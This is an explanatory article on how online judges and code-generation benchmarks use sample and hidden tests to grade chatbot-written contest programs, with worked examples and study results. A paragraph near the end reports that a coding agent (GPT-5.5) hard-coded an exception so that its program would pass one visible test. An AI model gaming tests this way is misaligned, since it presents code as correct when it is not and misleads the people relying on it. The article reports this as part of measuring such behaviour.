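# Sample tests and hidden tests: how programming-contest benchmarks measure whether a chatbot's code is correct

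## How does an online judge decide whether a program is correct?

Competitive programming is a sport in which people write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles against the clock. It began in the 1970s. The International Collegiate Programming Contest, in which universities enter teams of three, drew 60,948 students in its 2026 season by its own count. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Codeforces, a website that holds contests every week, has more than 500,000 active users. A server called an online judge grades the programs automatically. It compiles each one, runs it on inputs that the entrant has not seen, and sends back a result called the verdict.

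Researchers use contest problems, and sometimes the judges too, to measure how well large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) write code. The problems suit this purpose because they have precise statements and their answers can be graded mechanically. But the grade depends on the tests. Anyone can copy the sample tests, the few input-output examples printed in the problem statement, but the hidden tests, which the judge runs after submission, are harder to get. The official suite consists of the hidden tests written by the problem's setters, and a benchmark builder who cannot obtain it must use a substitute.

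### A contest problem

*Backspace*, a medium-difficulty Codeforces problem that Li and colleagues reprint, is typical. The program receives two strings of lowercase letters, *s* and *t*. Someone types *s* letter by letter but may press Backspace in place of any letter. Backspace deletes the last letter still on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program must print YES if the result can be *t*, and NO otherwise.

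The statement also sets input limits. One input may hold up to 100,000 such questions, each string may have up to 100,000 letters, and all the strings together may have at most 200,000. The program gets 2 seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. Last comes a single sample test with four questions and their answers: "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb", "aaa" cannot become "aaaa", and "aababa" can become "ababa". (Codeforces statements call each question a "test case". For the judge, a test is the whole input.)

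The limits rule out the obvious program, which tries every combination of letters and Backspace presses. A string of *n* letters allows 2ⁿ combinations. The longest starting string in the sample has six letters, which gives 64 combinations, so the program finishes at once. For 100,000 letters, the number of combinations has over 30,000 digits. A fast program works backwards from the ends of both strings. If the last letters match, it removes both. If they differ, it removes the last two letters of *s*, since a Backspace press replaces one and deletes the other. The answer is YES if *t* runs out, and the program needs only one pass. Both programs give the same output on the sample test.

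Plain errors of logic can also get through the sample. A program that prints YES whenever *s* ends in *t*, and NO otherwise, answers all four sample questions correctly. Li and colleagues also print one of the hidden tests, which has ten questions. The program gets the fifth wrong, because "wlclsnht" can become "ct" although it does not end that way. The other nine answers are right, but the program still fails the test because the whole output has to be correct. Over a hundred more demanding tests follow that one.

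### From submission to verdict

In Codeforces's early years, its creator, MikeMirzayanov, posted default contest rules that describe the judging procedure in detail. Other judges work similarly. The judge first compiles the program. If that fails, the entrant gets a compilation error and no tests run, so the program's logic is never checked. In *Beyond Pass Rate*, Arefin (2026) had nine small open models from 2024 write code in twelve programming languages and submitted it to the practice site LeetCode. Compilation errors made up 63.25% of the rejections.

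A program that compiles then runs on the tests one after another. To pass a test on Codeforces it has to do three things:

- finish with return code 0, the signal that it ended normally;
- stay within the time and memory limits, which apply to each test separately;
- print a correct answer.

A program that fails gets a verdict naming the type of failure: runtime error, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded or wrong answer. Codeforces has a few rarer verdicts, such as "idleness limit exceeded" for a program that goes a long time without using the processor. A program that passes every test in the full suite is accepted.

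In *Backspace*, the judge can compare the output with a stored answer, ignoring capitalization because the statement allows both "yes" and "Yes". Other problems have several acceptable outputs. The answer may be a decimal number whose last digits can differ harmlessly, or any sequence that satisfies a condition. For these problems, the setters need a checker, a program that decides whether an output is correct.

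Li and colleagues had to handle problems with more than one right answer when they built their own offline judge. By a rough criterion, that correct human solutions gave different outputs, these made up about a quarter of their validation set. They accepted only the most common human output instead of writing a checker for each problem. They ignored case and spacing, and treated decimal numbers as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001. They acknowledge that this can reject correct programs, so a model may be better than its score. They considered accepting any output that some human solution had produced, but that let through significantly more wrong programs.

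A validator is a program that checks whether a test input obeys the limits in the problem statement. Without one, a careless setter could test *Backspace* with a million letters, more than the statement allows, and fail a correct program. Validators matter most on Codeforces, where contestants can write tests too. A contestant can attempt a hack, which is a legal input designed to make someone else's program fail, and the system validates the input before running it. In *Codehacks*, Hort and Moonen (2025) counted 1,002,339 hacking attempts on the site, 15.4% of which broke the problem's input rules.

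### What the platforms reveal

Platforms differ a good deal in how much they tell an entrant about a failed program, and this shapes what researchers can measure.

LeetCode gives more detail about results than most online judges. According to its help pages, the "Run" button runs a program on the sample tests, which the user can edit, and the "Submit" button runs it on all the system's tests. *GitHub Copilot (2024)*, a study of Microsoft's coding assistant, lists what LeetCode returned for each submission: the status, the total number of tests and the number passed. A researcher can therefore see, for example, that a program passed 505 of 514 tests and ran out of time on larger inputs. That was ChatGPT's best result on one contest problem in *Comparing Software Developers with ChatGPT* (2023).

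Some researchers have used the number of tests passed as a grade. In *Unmasking the giant*, Arefin, Heya and colleagues (2023) used it to judge how wrong ChatGPT's incorrect solutions were, and Arefin's 2026 study scores a rejected program's correctness as the fraction of tests it passed. Whether this is sensible depends partly on whether the judge continues after a failure, which LeetCode's help pages don't say. If it stops at the first failed test, the count gives only that test's position in the list, and the program might have passed or failed everything after it. The help pages are also imprecise about the size of the test suite. LeetCode's *Start your Coding Practice* mentions "hundreds of thousands of test cases" for a submission, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 514.

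Codeforces judges programs in stages. Under the default rules, a program submitted during a contest runs only on a small set of tests called pretests. The contestant learns either that the program passed them all or which pretest it failed first, and with what verdict. Contestants who have passed the pretests may then lock their solution, after which they can't change it, and read the programs of the others in their "room" of about forty people. They can try to "hack" these programs by submitting a test that makes them fail. A successful hack earns 100 points and a failed one loses 50. After the contest the remaining programs run on the main set of tests, and a problem counts as solved only if the program passes every one. "Pretests passed" is therefore a provisional result, and many contestants have lost points in this final stage.

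These rules are old, and practice seems to have changed. In *Hacking (as a CF feature) does not fit modern competitive programming*, a problem-setter reports that a Codeforces coordinator asked for pretests identical to the final tests on every problem. That would leave hackers much less to find during a round, although one setter's experience is weak evidence of a site-wide policy. Some rounds still regularly include hacking after the contest. The Codeforces user qwexd describes a 12-hour phase after Educational, Div. 3 and Div. 4 rounds in which anyone can look for inputs that break other people's programs.

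Teams in ICPC contests learn much less about their submissions. Under the 2026 World Finals rules, a submission is either accepted or rejected, and a rejection carries one of four labels: compilation error, run-time error, time-limit exceeded or wrong answer. The rules don't provide for a count of tests passed. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, and then by total time, which includes 20 penalty minutes for each rejected attempt, except compilation errors, at a problem they later solved. A problem that a team never solves adds nothing to its score, even if its program failed only one test.

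The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for secondary-school students, does give partial points, but its rule is stricter than awarding points for each test passed. Under the 2026 rules, each task is worth 100 points, which the setters divide among groups of tests called subtasks. A subtask's score is normally the lowest score on any of its tests, so a program that completely fails one test gets zero for that subtask but keeps its points from the others. If a program does not fully solve a subtask, the system reports the number of the first test with the lowest score and a reason, such as "Execution timed out", but reveals nothing about the test's contents. The sample tests usually form their own subtask, numbered 0, which is worth zero points in IOI's *grading environment*.

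The IOI also forbids contestants from working out the hidden tests from the feedback and fitting a program to them. The organisers treat such a program as cheating if it would solve significantly fewer tests when the test data is replaced with an equivalent set, such as one generated from a different random seed.

### Why benchmark builders often lack the official suite

The IOI releases its test data to contestants and team leaders after each day of competition. Typically, though, only the organisers have access to the tests and everyone else can just submit code, according to Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *ProBench*. Their benchmark therefore sends each generated program to the site where the problem first appeared. Many other benchmarks run programs offline, on whatever tests their builders could collect or produce.

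Codeforces shows hidden tests on its result pages once a contest is over, and Li and colleagues scraped them for their CodeContests dataset. But the site does not display a test in full if it is longer than about 400 characters, and a *Backspace* input can hold 200,000 letters. If a program's number of steps grows with the square of the input length, it needs about 160,000 steps on 400 letters, which take a computer a fraction of a second. On 200,000 letters it needs 40 billion, far too many for the 2-second limit. A scraped suite therefore lacks the long tests that enforce the time limit, and can accept a program that the official suite would reject as too slow.

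Hort and Moonen ran into the same obstacle when they collected hacks through Codeforces's programming interface, which replaces the middle of long inputs with three dots. They had to discard 104,765 of 393,382 successful hacks, more than a quarter, because nobody could reconstruct the input. The loss is unlikely to be random because, as they point out, making a program exceed its time limit often takes as many lines of input as the problem allows.

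### Why benchmarks run the code

The usual headline score is pass@1, the chance that a single program generated by the model passes every test, averaged over the problems. On LeetCode, this is the share of solutions accepted on the first submission, the measure used in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025).

Comparing a program's text with a reference solution takes less work than running the program. CodeBLEU, a metric from 2020, compares syntax and meaning as well as words. Arefin nevertheless prefers execution because it directly measures what a program does. Li and colleagues explain that changing a single character can completely change a program's behaviour, and that two correct solutions to the same problem can look nothing alike.

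AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 code-writing system, produced a solution to *Backspace* that contains two identical lines in a row, each of which removes one letter from *s*. Deleting one of them barely changes the text, but a press of Backspace then uses up one letter instead of two, and the program wrongly reports that "ababa" can become "bb". A text metric would rate the broken program as very close to the original, and would probably rate a correct C++ program that used another method much lower. Running the programs ranks them correctly, provided that the test suite includes an input on which the broken one fails.

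## What does it show when a program passes most of the tests?

The number of tests that a single rejected program passed can be a very misleading measure of how close it is to correct. A program that passed 18 out of 20 may be far from right, and one that passed none may be nearly right, as four faulty solutions to one small problem show.

### Four wrong programs

The problem is a textbook exercise in which a program must read a list of whole numbers and print the largest sum of any block of one or more adjacent numbers. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, the answer is 9, from the block 4, −1, 6. The list may hold up to 100,000 numbers, each between minus a billion and a billion, and the program must finish within one second.

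A correct program reads the list once. At each number, it finds the largest sum of a block that ends there, which is the larger of the number alone and the number plus the largest sum ending one place earlier. In the example these sums are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 9. The program keeps the largest sum so far and prints it at the end.

Suppose the official suite has 20 tests. Fourteen are ordinary, with short lists of small numbers, some positive and some negative. Two lists contain only negative numbers. Two are short but have sums above 2,147,483,647, the most that a 32-bit integer can hold. The last two have the full 100,000 numbers, all of them small. The four programs are:

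- Program A sets its largest sum to 0 before it starts reading. This does no harm unless every number is negative. For −4, −2, −7 the answer is −2, but A prints 0.
- Program B adds up every possible block. Its answers are always right, but a list of 100,000 numbers has about 5 billion blocks, and B runs out of time.
- Program C uses the correct method but stores its sums in 32 bits. Given three numbers of a billion each, its running total wraps round to a negative number at the third, and C prints 2 billion instead of 3 billion.
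- Program D also uses the correct method, but prints "Answer: 9" where the judge expects "9".

Programs A, B and C each pass 18 tests and D passes none, but these scores don't match how much repair each program needs. A needs a different starting value, C needs a wider number type, and D needs one word removed. B needs a new algorithm, and finding a fast algorithm is usually what a contest problem is meant to test.

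Real programs fail in the same ways. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, had ChatGPT solve LeetCode problems in five programming languages. One of its programs had to label a box "Bulky", "Heavy", "Both" or "Neither". It stored a single label and checked whether that label was "Bulky" and "Heavy" at once, which is impossible, so it never printed "Both". Like A, it is right on every test except one kind, and its score depends on how many tests of that kind the suite contains. Another program, written in C, called a function before declaring it, so it didn't compile and, like D, passed no tests, although one added line would declare the function.

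### How the choice of tests sets the score

If the setters add 40 ordinary tests, program A passes 58 of 60, and its score rises from 90% to almost 97% even though its code hasn't changed. If they add 40 all-negative lists instead, it passes 18 of 60, or 30%. Its score is the proportion of tests that include at least one number that isn't negative.

Test suites sometimes change after people have submitted their programs. LeetCode's *New Contest Rule (Updated in Sep 2024)* invites users to contribute tests after a contest and provides for rejudging programs that the site wrongly accepted. Extra valid tests can only move an all-or-nothing verdict from accepted to rejected, whereas A's score went up under the fraction rule. In *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, every model's score fell as the number of tests grew, including those of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

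A benchmark builder without the official suite might generate tests at random, but random lists almost never expose the fault in A. If each of 20 numbers is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all of them are negative is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Ten thousand such tests would have roughly a 1% chance of catching the fault. An all-negative list is even less likely when lists are longer, but much more likely when they are very short. A generator that first picks a random length between 1 and 100 produces one about once in 100 tests, mainly because some of its lists have only one or two numbers.

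Random tests easily expose the other faults. If the values range up to a billion in size, the sums of 20 numbers often pass the 32-bit limit, which exposes C's fault. A single random list of 100,000 numbers is enough to expose B's. So 10,000 passes on random 20-number lists with large values practically rule out C's fault, but provide almost no evidence about A's or B's.

Tests also overlap. Any of the four programs that passes one of the 14 ordinary tests passes them all, so a single ordinary test shows as much about these programs as all 14. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure this overlap. For each problem, they make a grid with a row for every wrong program and a column for every official test, and enter 1 where the program fails and 0 where it passes. They then calculate the grid's rank, which is the smallest number of columns that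 can be scaled and added to produce all the others.

For programs A to D, the grid looks like this, with one column for each kind of test:

| Program | Ordinary (14 tests) | All negative (2) | Large sums (2) | Full length (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The full grid has 20 columns but a rank of 4, so one test of each kind distinguishes the four programs as well as all 20 tests do. On that smaller suite, A, B and C score 75% instead of 90%. The 40 extra ordinary tests don't change the rank because they only repeat the first column.

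On a sample of 100 real contest problems, Luo and colleagues found that most ranks were below 20, though some approached 30. Their finished benchmark has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs. They chose the wrong programs so that the number for each problem equals its rank, which means a problem has about 11 independent patterns of failure on average. That average excludes the simplest problems, because they dropped any with a rank below 5. They also dropped the roughly 5% of collected problems for which at least one test caught every wrong program on file.

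The rank depends on which wrong programs the researchers happened to have. The next program may make a mistake that shows up only on a test that had looked redundant, so setters have good reason to keep overlapping tests. But the overlap distorts the count of passed tests, because a program gets credit repeatedly for the same correct behaviour.

Setters choose tests to expose particular mistakes, and they use their judgement to decide how many to write for each one. The tests are therefore not a random sample of the inputs a program will get in use, so the fraction it passes doesn't estimate how often it will work. For example, A's score of 18 out of 20 doesn't predict how often it would correctly find a company's best run of months from its monthly profits. It would be right for every company that had ever had a profitable month and wrong for every start-up that had only lost money.

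Finally, a program can pass tests without solving any of the problem. *Evaluating ChatGPT-3.5 Efficiency in Solving Coding Problems of Different Complexity Levels* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2024) reprints a LeetCode problem that asks whether a walker's path crosses itself. The answer is true for two of the three sample tests, so a program that always returns "true" passes those two. Guessing is hopeless on the largest-sum problem, where the answer could be any of about 100 trillion numbers, and nearly so on *Backspace*, where a program guessing at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing a test of ten yes-or-no questions. Passing half the tests can therefore mean real progress on one problem and none on another.

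### When the judge stops at the first failure

The discussion so far has assumed that the judge runs every test, but many judges don't. Kattis' *How judging works* explains that the site, which hosts contests and practice problems, always runs the tests in the same order and stops at the first error.

LeetCode, too, almost certainly stops at the first failed test. Its help pages don't make this clear, but Liu and colleagues write that it does, and the feedback they reprint for the box program is consistent with that, giving one failing input under the label "Last test case". This evidence comes from LeetCode's users, not from the company.

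If so, the order of the tests matters as much as their content. The table below gives the counts for the four programs when the 20 tests run in the order this section introduced them (ordinary, all negative, large sums, full length) and when they run in reverse.

| Program | Tests passed if all 20 run | Count if judging stops early | Count if it stops early, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (starts at 0) | 18 | 14 | 4 |
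| B (too slow) | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| C (32-bit sums) | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| D (misprint) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B ranks above C and C above A in one order, and the ranking turns upside down in the other.

A program with a low count may still pass most of the tests. The wrong answers that Liu and colleagues collected on problems from 2022 onwards passed 25% of about 109 tests on average, or roughly 27. A program with that count fails test 28 but could pass any number of the 81 tests after it, so its real score is between 25% and 99%. Liu and colleagues therefore call LeetCode's pass rates a lower bound.

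The position of the first failure is somewhat informative if one knows how the setters ordered the tests. According to labuladong's *LeetCode Guide*, a tutorial for people practising on the site, later tests have larger inputs, so a program that fails on them is generally correct but too slow. The results of Liu and colleagues agree. On problems from 2022 onwards, programs that ran out of time had passed 51% of the tests on average, twice the average for programs that gave wrong answers. On older problems, the averages were 74% for programs that ran out of time and 25% for those that gave wrong answers. The ChatGPT program that timed out after passing 505 of 514 tests looks like another B.

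*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) makes a similar assumption about the failed-test numbers that Codeforces reports. It gathers 200 wrong human submissions for each of 500 problems and treats failure on a later test as a sign of a more complex error. That is reasonable where setters put the simple tests first. But the test number then reflects how hard an error is to expose, and an error that is hard to expose can still be easy to fix, like the wrong starting value in A.

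### How wrong were ChatGPT's wrong answers?

In 2023, Arefin and colleagues made the best-known attempt to grade a chatbot's failures by tests passed. They pasted 2,792 prompts based on LeetCode problems into ChatGPT by hand and submitted the resulting Python programs to the site. They gave 723 complete problems each to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also gave each model 673 problems without the examples and input limits, to see whether it had memorised the solutions. They reported results separately for problems from before and after September 2021, when the models' training data ended. GPT-3.5 solved 13% of the complete problems from after that date, and GPT-4 solved 26%.

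They then took the wrong programs that had run without crashing and asked how wrong they were. If most were only slightly wrong, they reasoned, users could fix them with minor changes. For problems about algorithms, the largest group, the wrong programs divided as follows (the bands here are wider than the original ones, and the figures are rounded):

| Tests passed | GPT-3.5, older problems | GPT-4, older problems | GPT-3.5, newer problems | GPT-4, newer problems |
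|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 43% | 45% | 54% | 50% |
| 10–20% | 17% | 18% | 16% | 16% |
| 20–50% | 18% | 13% | 12% | 17% |
| 50–90% | 16% | 11% | 16% | 15% |
| Over 90% | 7% | 13% | 2% | 3% |

Results for data structure problems were similar, with 35 to 43% of wrong programs in the lowest band and 2 to 7% in the highest. The figures for string problems vary widely, but they are based on only a handful of programs. Arefin and colleagues concluded that a wrong program was "very likely to be far detached from the correct solution", and they drew the same conclusion from the same table in the conference version.

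The table alone can't support that. If LeetCode stops at the first failure, the lowest band contains every program that failed early, however it would have done on the remaining tests. Luo and colleagues' data give some idea of how much this could matter, because they used only problems for which they had every wrong program's result on every test. Just 13% of the wrong submissions in their collection passed less than 20% of the tests. In the ChatGPT table, between 59% and 70% of the wrong programs passed no more than 20%. Early stopping would produce a gap in this direction, but it may not explain the whole gap, because the problems were different and people don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

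The study by Liu and colleagues provides better evidence for the conclusion, because it had people read the code. Two graduate students sorted 157 wrong answers to 50 problems, all by GPT-3.5, according to the repair each needed. They agreed on 115 at first and settled the rest with a senior analyst. In 62 cases the algorithm didn't suit the problem, and another 51 programs needed changes to more than five lines in several places, which together make up 72% of the sample. The other 44 needed smaller repairs, and eight of those needed little more than a changed operator. When GPT-3.5 was given the failed test and up to five attempts, it repaired only 25 of the 157.

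Arefin and colleagues were probably right about most of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, although their measure could not have shown it. More than a quarter of the programs in the hand-sorted sample were fairly close to correct, and a low number of passed tests does not distinguish them from the rest.

Across large groups of programs, the number of tests passed is related to some extent to the size of the repair needed, so averages can be informative about a model even when individual counts are poor guides. All 33 wrong answers to hard problems needed a new algorithm or a large repair, compared with 65 of 89 for medium problems and 15 of 35 for easy ones. Average pass rates on older problems followed the same order, at 19% for hard, 31% for medium and 47% for easy. On newer problems, however, the rates for hard and medium were both 21%, and the rate for easy was 38%.

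Li and Krishnamachari used the same measure on a larger set, running GPT-3.5 on 1,475 LeetCode problems. It solved 92% of the easy problems, 79% of the medium ones and 51% of the hard ones. The problems were numbered 1825 or lower, so they were old enough for their solutions to have been in the training data. For the unsolved problems, they treated the share of tests passed as a sign of how close the program was to being correct. Many of the failed programs for medium and hard problems passed less than 10% of the tests, but more medium than hard ones passed between 90 and 99%.

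They also tried to improve the failed programs. At each difficulty level, they chose 20 unsolved problems and 10 solved ones, showed GPT-3.5 a test its program had failed, and asked for a new program. The number of tests passed rose by 38% on easy problems, 60% on medium ones and 45% on hard ones. Many of the failed tests were examples already in the original prompt. If such a test comes first in the suite, misreading it is enough to make the count zero.

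An increase in the number of tests passed is as hard to interpret as the number itself. Suppose a program has both A's fault, the wrong starting value, and C's, the wrong number type. If the judge runs the ordinary tests first and stops at the first failure, the program passes 14 tests. Fixing the starting value raises the count to 16. Fixing the number type instead improves the program just as much but leaves the count at 14, because the judge still stops before it reaches the tests with large sums.

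None of the later LeetCode studies discussed here gives the same breakdown for models from 2025 or 2026. Arefin's 2026 study comes closest, but its models date from 2024. Their wrong answers cluster at exactly zero tests passed, and few pass only some of the tests. Arefin acknowledges that the data do little to separate almost-correct programs from completely wrong ones. The scoring may have enlarged the cluster, because a rejected program scores zero when no test count is available. The 2023 distribution therefore describes only GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4, and there is no good reason to expect a current model's failures to follow it.

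## How often is a program that passes the sample tests wrong?

In the best recent measurement, at least one in ten model-written programs that passed every sample test was wrong. That figure is an average over several models and 41 problems. When the model is weak or the problem is hard, programs that pass the samples can easily be wrong more often than right.

### What the samples leave out

Problem setters write sample tests to show the input and output format and to clear up misreadings of the problem statement. People need to be able to follow the samples by hand, so they are small and seldom include the largest allowed sizes or awkward special cases. There are also few of them. Problems in the CodeContests test set had 1.7 sample tests on average, compared with 9.4 hidden tests that Li and colleagues could scrape.

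For the largest-sum problem, the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6 would make a natural sample. Programs A, B and C all print 9 for it, so the sample doesn't reveal the wrong starting value, the slow algorithm or the narrow number type. Only D fails, because of its extra word, which is the kind of mistake samples catch well.

Current models don't seem to need samples to understand a problem. In *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, Silva and Perera (2026) took 80 recent problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and replaced the samples with a description of the input and output formats. In one attempt, gpt-5-mini solved 46% of the problems, up from 41% with the samples, and gemini-3-flash solved 63%, up from 60%. The increases may be noise, since there were only three runs of each, but there is no sign that removing the samples lowered either model's score.

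### What passing the samples implies

How far a sample pass should raise confidence depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose a share *p* of a model's programs is correct, and a wrong program passes the samples with chance *b*. Correct programs always pass. By Bayes' rule, the share of correct programs among those that pass is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

A weak model might get 10% of its programs right, a little below GPT-3.5's 13% on newer LeetCode problems. If 20% of wrong programs pass the samples (*b* = 20%), then out of 1,000 programs, 100 are correct and pass, and 180 of the 900 wrong ones also pass. Only 36% of the 280 passing programs are correct. At the same *b*, a strong model that gets 80% right has 800 correct programs and 40 wrong ones that pass, so 95% of its passing programs are correct.

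In practice *b* probably differs between models too. A strong model makes fewer crude mistakes, so more of its wrong programs may be subtle enough to pass the samples. If half of its wrong programs pass, that makes 100 instead of 40, and the share of its passing programs that are correct falls to 89%.

The value of *p* also changes from problem to problem. When its prompt included the examples, gpt-5-mini solved 83% of Silva and Perera's easy problems and 21% of the hard ones. If *b* is 20% for both, a program that passes the samples has a 96% chance of being correct on an easy problem and a 57% chance on a hard one, a difference that readers can't see in a single figure for the whole benchmark.

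### At least one in ten on new problems

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, measured the gap on 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026. They wanted to build tests with Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in January 2026, and chose newer problems because the model might have learned the pitfalls of older ones during training.

Xie and colleagues collected 1,964 attempts by language models, 1,640 written in a single reply and 324 by coding agents, which can run programs and revise their work. Of these, 596 compiled and passed every sample test. The official test suites weren't available, so they ran the 596 on inputs from several test generators, after a validator removed illegal inputs. They took the expected output from three accepted human solutions, and used an input only if at least two of these ran successfully and all successful runs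 gave the same output. These tests exposed logic bugs in 63 of the 596 programs, or 10.6%.

The samples had already rejected most of the wrong programs. If the other 533 programs were all correct, *p* was 27%, and 63 of the 1,431 wrong programs passed the samples, so *b* was about 4%. About one in ten of the programs that passed was still wrong, because so many were wrong to start with.

The true share of wrong programs is higher. Xie and colleagues left out programs that were only too slow, since timeouts depend on the speed of the computer. Program B would have counted as bug-free, although a contest judge would reject it. They also could count a bug only if one of their generated inputs exposed it, so a program that fails only on a rare input they didn't generate is still among the 533.

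Errors in the other direction look unlikely. Xie and colleagues compared 1,795 of the expected outputs with the most common answers from model-written programs that had passed the samples. The two differed in 15 cases. Brute force showed that the human solutions were right in 13 of these, all on one problem. The other two inputs were too large for brute force, but they judged that the programs had shared a mistake there too.

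Xie and colleagues say the programs came from a range of models, apparently including some from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but they give no breakdown, so the 10.6% can't be attributed to any one model. The rate also varies between problems. In a follow-up check, 62 buggy programs came from just 19 of the problems. The study excluded problems with more than one acceptable answer.

### Which tests catch what the samples miss

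The same experiment compared six sources of tests. One was a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which received the problem statement and one correct human solution. The others were the sample tests, random inputs, and reconstructions of the earlier CodeContests, EvalPlus and CodeContests+ generators. The table gives the average share of the 63 buggy programs that each source would catch with one input and with up to 50.

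| Source of tests | 1 input | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sample tests | 0% | 0% |
| CodeContests method | 7.5% | 50.5% |
| EvalPlus-style method | 12.3% | 71.1% |
| Random inputs | 17.5% | 45.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 20.5% | 80.9% |
| Coding agent | 22.3% | 95.2% |

The samples score zero because every program in the pool had already passed them. About 50 random inputs together still miss more than half of the bugs that the samples miss, and they would miss A's wrong starting value if the lists were long.

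The agent missed three of the 63 programs. The pool includes only bugs that at least one method found, so the percentages don't account for bugs that every method missed. The other methods together caught all 63, so the agent found no bug that all the others had missed. Its lead over CodeContests+ at 50 inputs is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 33. At 20 inputs the interval includes zero.

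Running code seems to account for part of the agent's success. In a separate comparison on the 19 problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 90% of the buggy programs with 50 inputs when it worked as an agent that could try out its inputs, and 67% when it had to write all its tests in one reply. Mixing inputs from four such replies raised the 67% to 79%, and the remaining gap with the agent was no longer statistically clear.

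### Choosing among many attempts

A system can also use the sample tests as a filter, generating many programs for a problem and submitting only those that pass. Passing the samples is then weaker evidence that a program is correct.

In 2022, AlphaCode used the sample tests to choose which programs to submit. It generated up to a million programs per problem and could submit ten. Filtering by the samples removed about 99% of the programs, but could still leave tens of thousands of candidates for a problem. On about 10% of problems, no program passed the samples. With a million programs per problem, the largest model found one that passed the samples for 92% of the validation problems, but the best system solved only 34%. On roughly six in ten of the problems where a program passed the samples, all ten submissions failed.

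An example shows why many attempts have this effect. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy problems, which a model solves in 80% of attempts, and 50 hard ones, which it solves in 0.1% of attempts. Suppose also that a wrong program passes the sample tests 5% of the time.

With one attempt per problem, about 43 programs pass the samples and 40 of them are correct, or 93%. Nearly all the passes come from easy problems, because a single attempt at a hard problem usually fails the samples. If the model instead makes 1,000 attempts at each problem and picks one at random from those that pass, it will have a candidate for all 100 problems. About 49 of the easy picks are correct, but only one of the hard picks is, since about 50 wrong programs pass the samples on hard problems for every correct one. The model now solves 50 problems instead of 40, but only 50% of its picks are correct, down from 93%.

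So filtering by samples is worth doing, but passing them is only weak evidence that the chosen program is correct, because the search continued until it found a program that passed.

Using sample tests to choose among programs can improve results only slightly. In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to correct its own contest solutions. In a single attempt, it solved 70%, 62% and 60% of the problems in three benchmark sets. Generating 16 programs and picking one that passed the samples raised this to 74%, 64% and 61%. The remaining failures don't give the share of sample-passing programs that were wrong, because they include problems on which none of the 16 passed the samples. Picking the passing program with the longest chain of reasoning did worse than a single attempt on all three sets.

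Repairing a program until it passes the samples carries a similar risk. Silva and Perera compared several methods, using two models, on 37 hard problems and counted how often each method produced a program that passed the samples but failed the hidden tests. They call this the "overconfidence gap". For both models, it was largest with CodeSIM, which repairs the code until it passes the samples.

A system could also cheat by writing the sample answers directly into its program, but this seems to be rare. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), coding agents were told that the visible tests were the only ones that mattered. A search for hard-coded answers across all the models, problems and languages in the study found two cases, both by GPT-5.5 on the same problem. The model had worked out a nearly correct rule, then added an exception for one test that contradicted it.

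### Choosing by agreement

If thousands of programs pass the samples, a system needs another way to choose which ones to submit. AlphaCode used a second model to generate more inputs, ran the surviving programs on them, and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. This method doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. Li and colleagues suggest that correct programs tend to behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many different ways. Clustering raised the share of validation problems solved from 31.8% to 34.2%, still far below what a perfect choice from the same programs would have achieved.

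Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) still used clustering in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. They combined it with a ranking step and reached the gold-medal level at IOI 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download.

The choice of inputs also matters here. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, had a large Qwen model write 64 programs per problem and selected one by voting on the programs' outputs. A single program was right on 74.7% of their LiveCodeBench problems. Voting on random inputs raised this to 78.9%. They then trained an agent to look for inputs on which two candidate programs disagree, and voting on those inputs gave 82.9%.

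They also tried a model that scores programs without running them. On their set of Codeforces problems, the program it scored highest out of eight was right 39.7% of the time, no better than a random pick. With 64 candidates, the figure fell to 34.4%, because there were more chances for a wrong program to get a high score.

Agreement fails when many programs share a mistake, as happened in the 15 disputed votes in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

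### Models that test their own code

A model can also write its own tests. In *CODET*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked a model for both programs and tests, grouped the programs that passed the same tests, and chose one from the group with the best combination of size and tests passed. On HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, the share of problems solved rose from 47.0% to 65.8%. On CodeContests, it rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. Each test needed an expected output, and a model that can't solve a contest problem will often get that output wrong too.

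Contestants get round this by writing a second, simple program that is too slow for the time limit but easy to get right, and comparing the two programs' answers on thousands of small random inputs. On the largest-sum problem, B could serve as the slow program for checking A. One in eight random lists of three numbers is entirely negative, so testing 20 random lists of that length gives a 93% chance of exposing A's fault.

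Models can check their programs against the sample tests before submitting only if they can run code, and many evaluations have not allowed that. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) compared rejected submissions by people and by o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. o3-mini had 45 more submissions that failed the sample tests than the people did. People can run those tests before submitting, but o3-mini could not.

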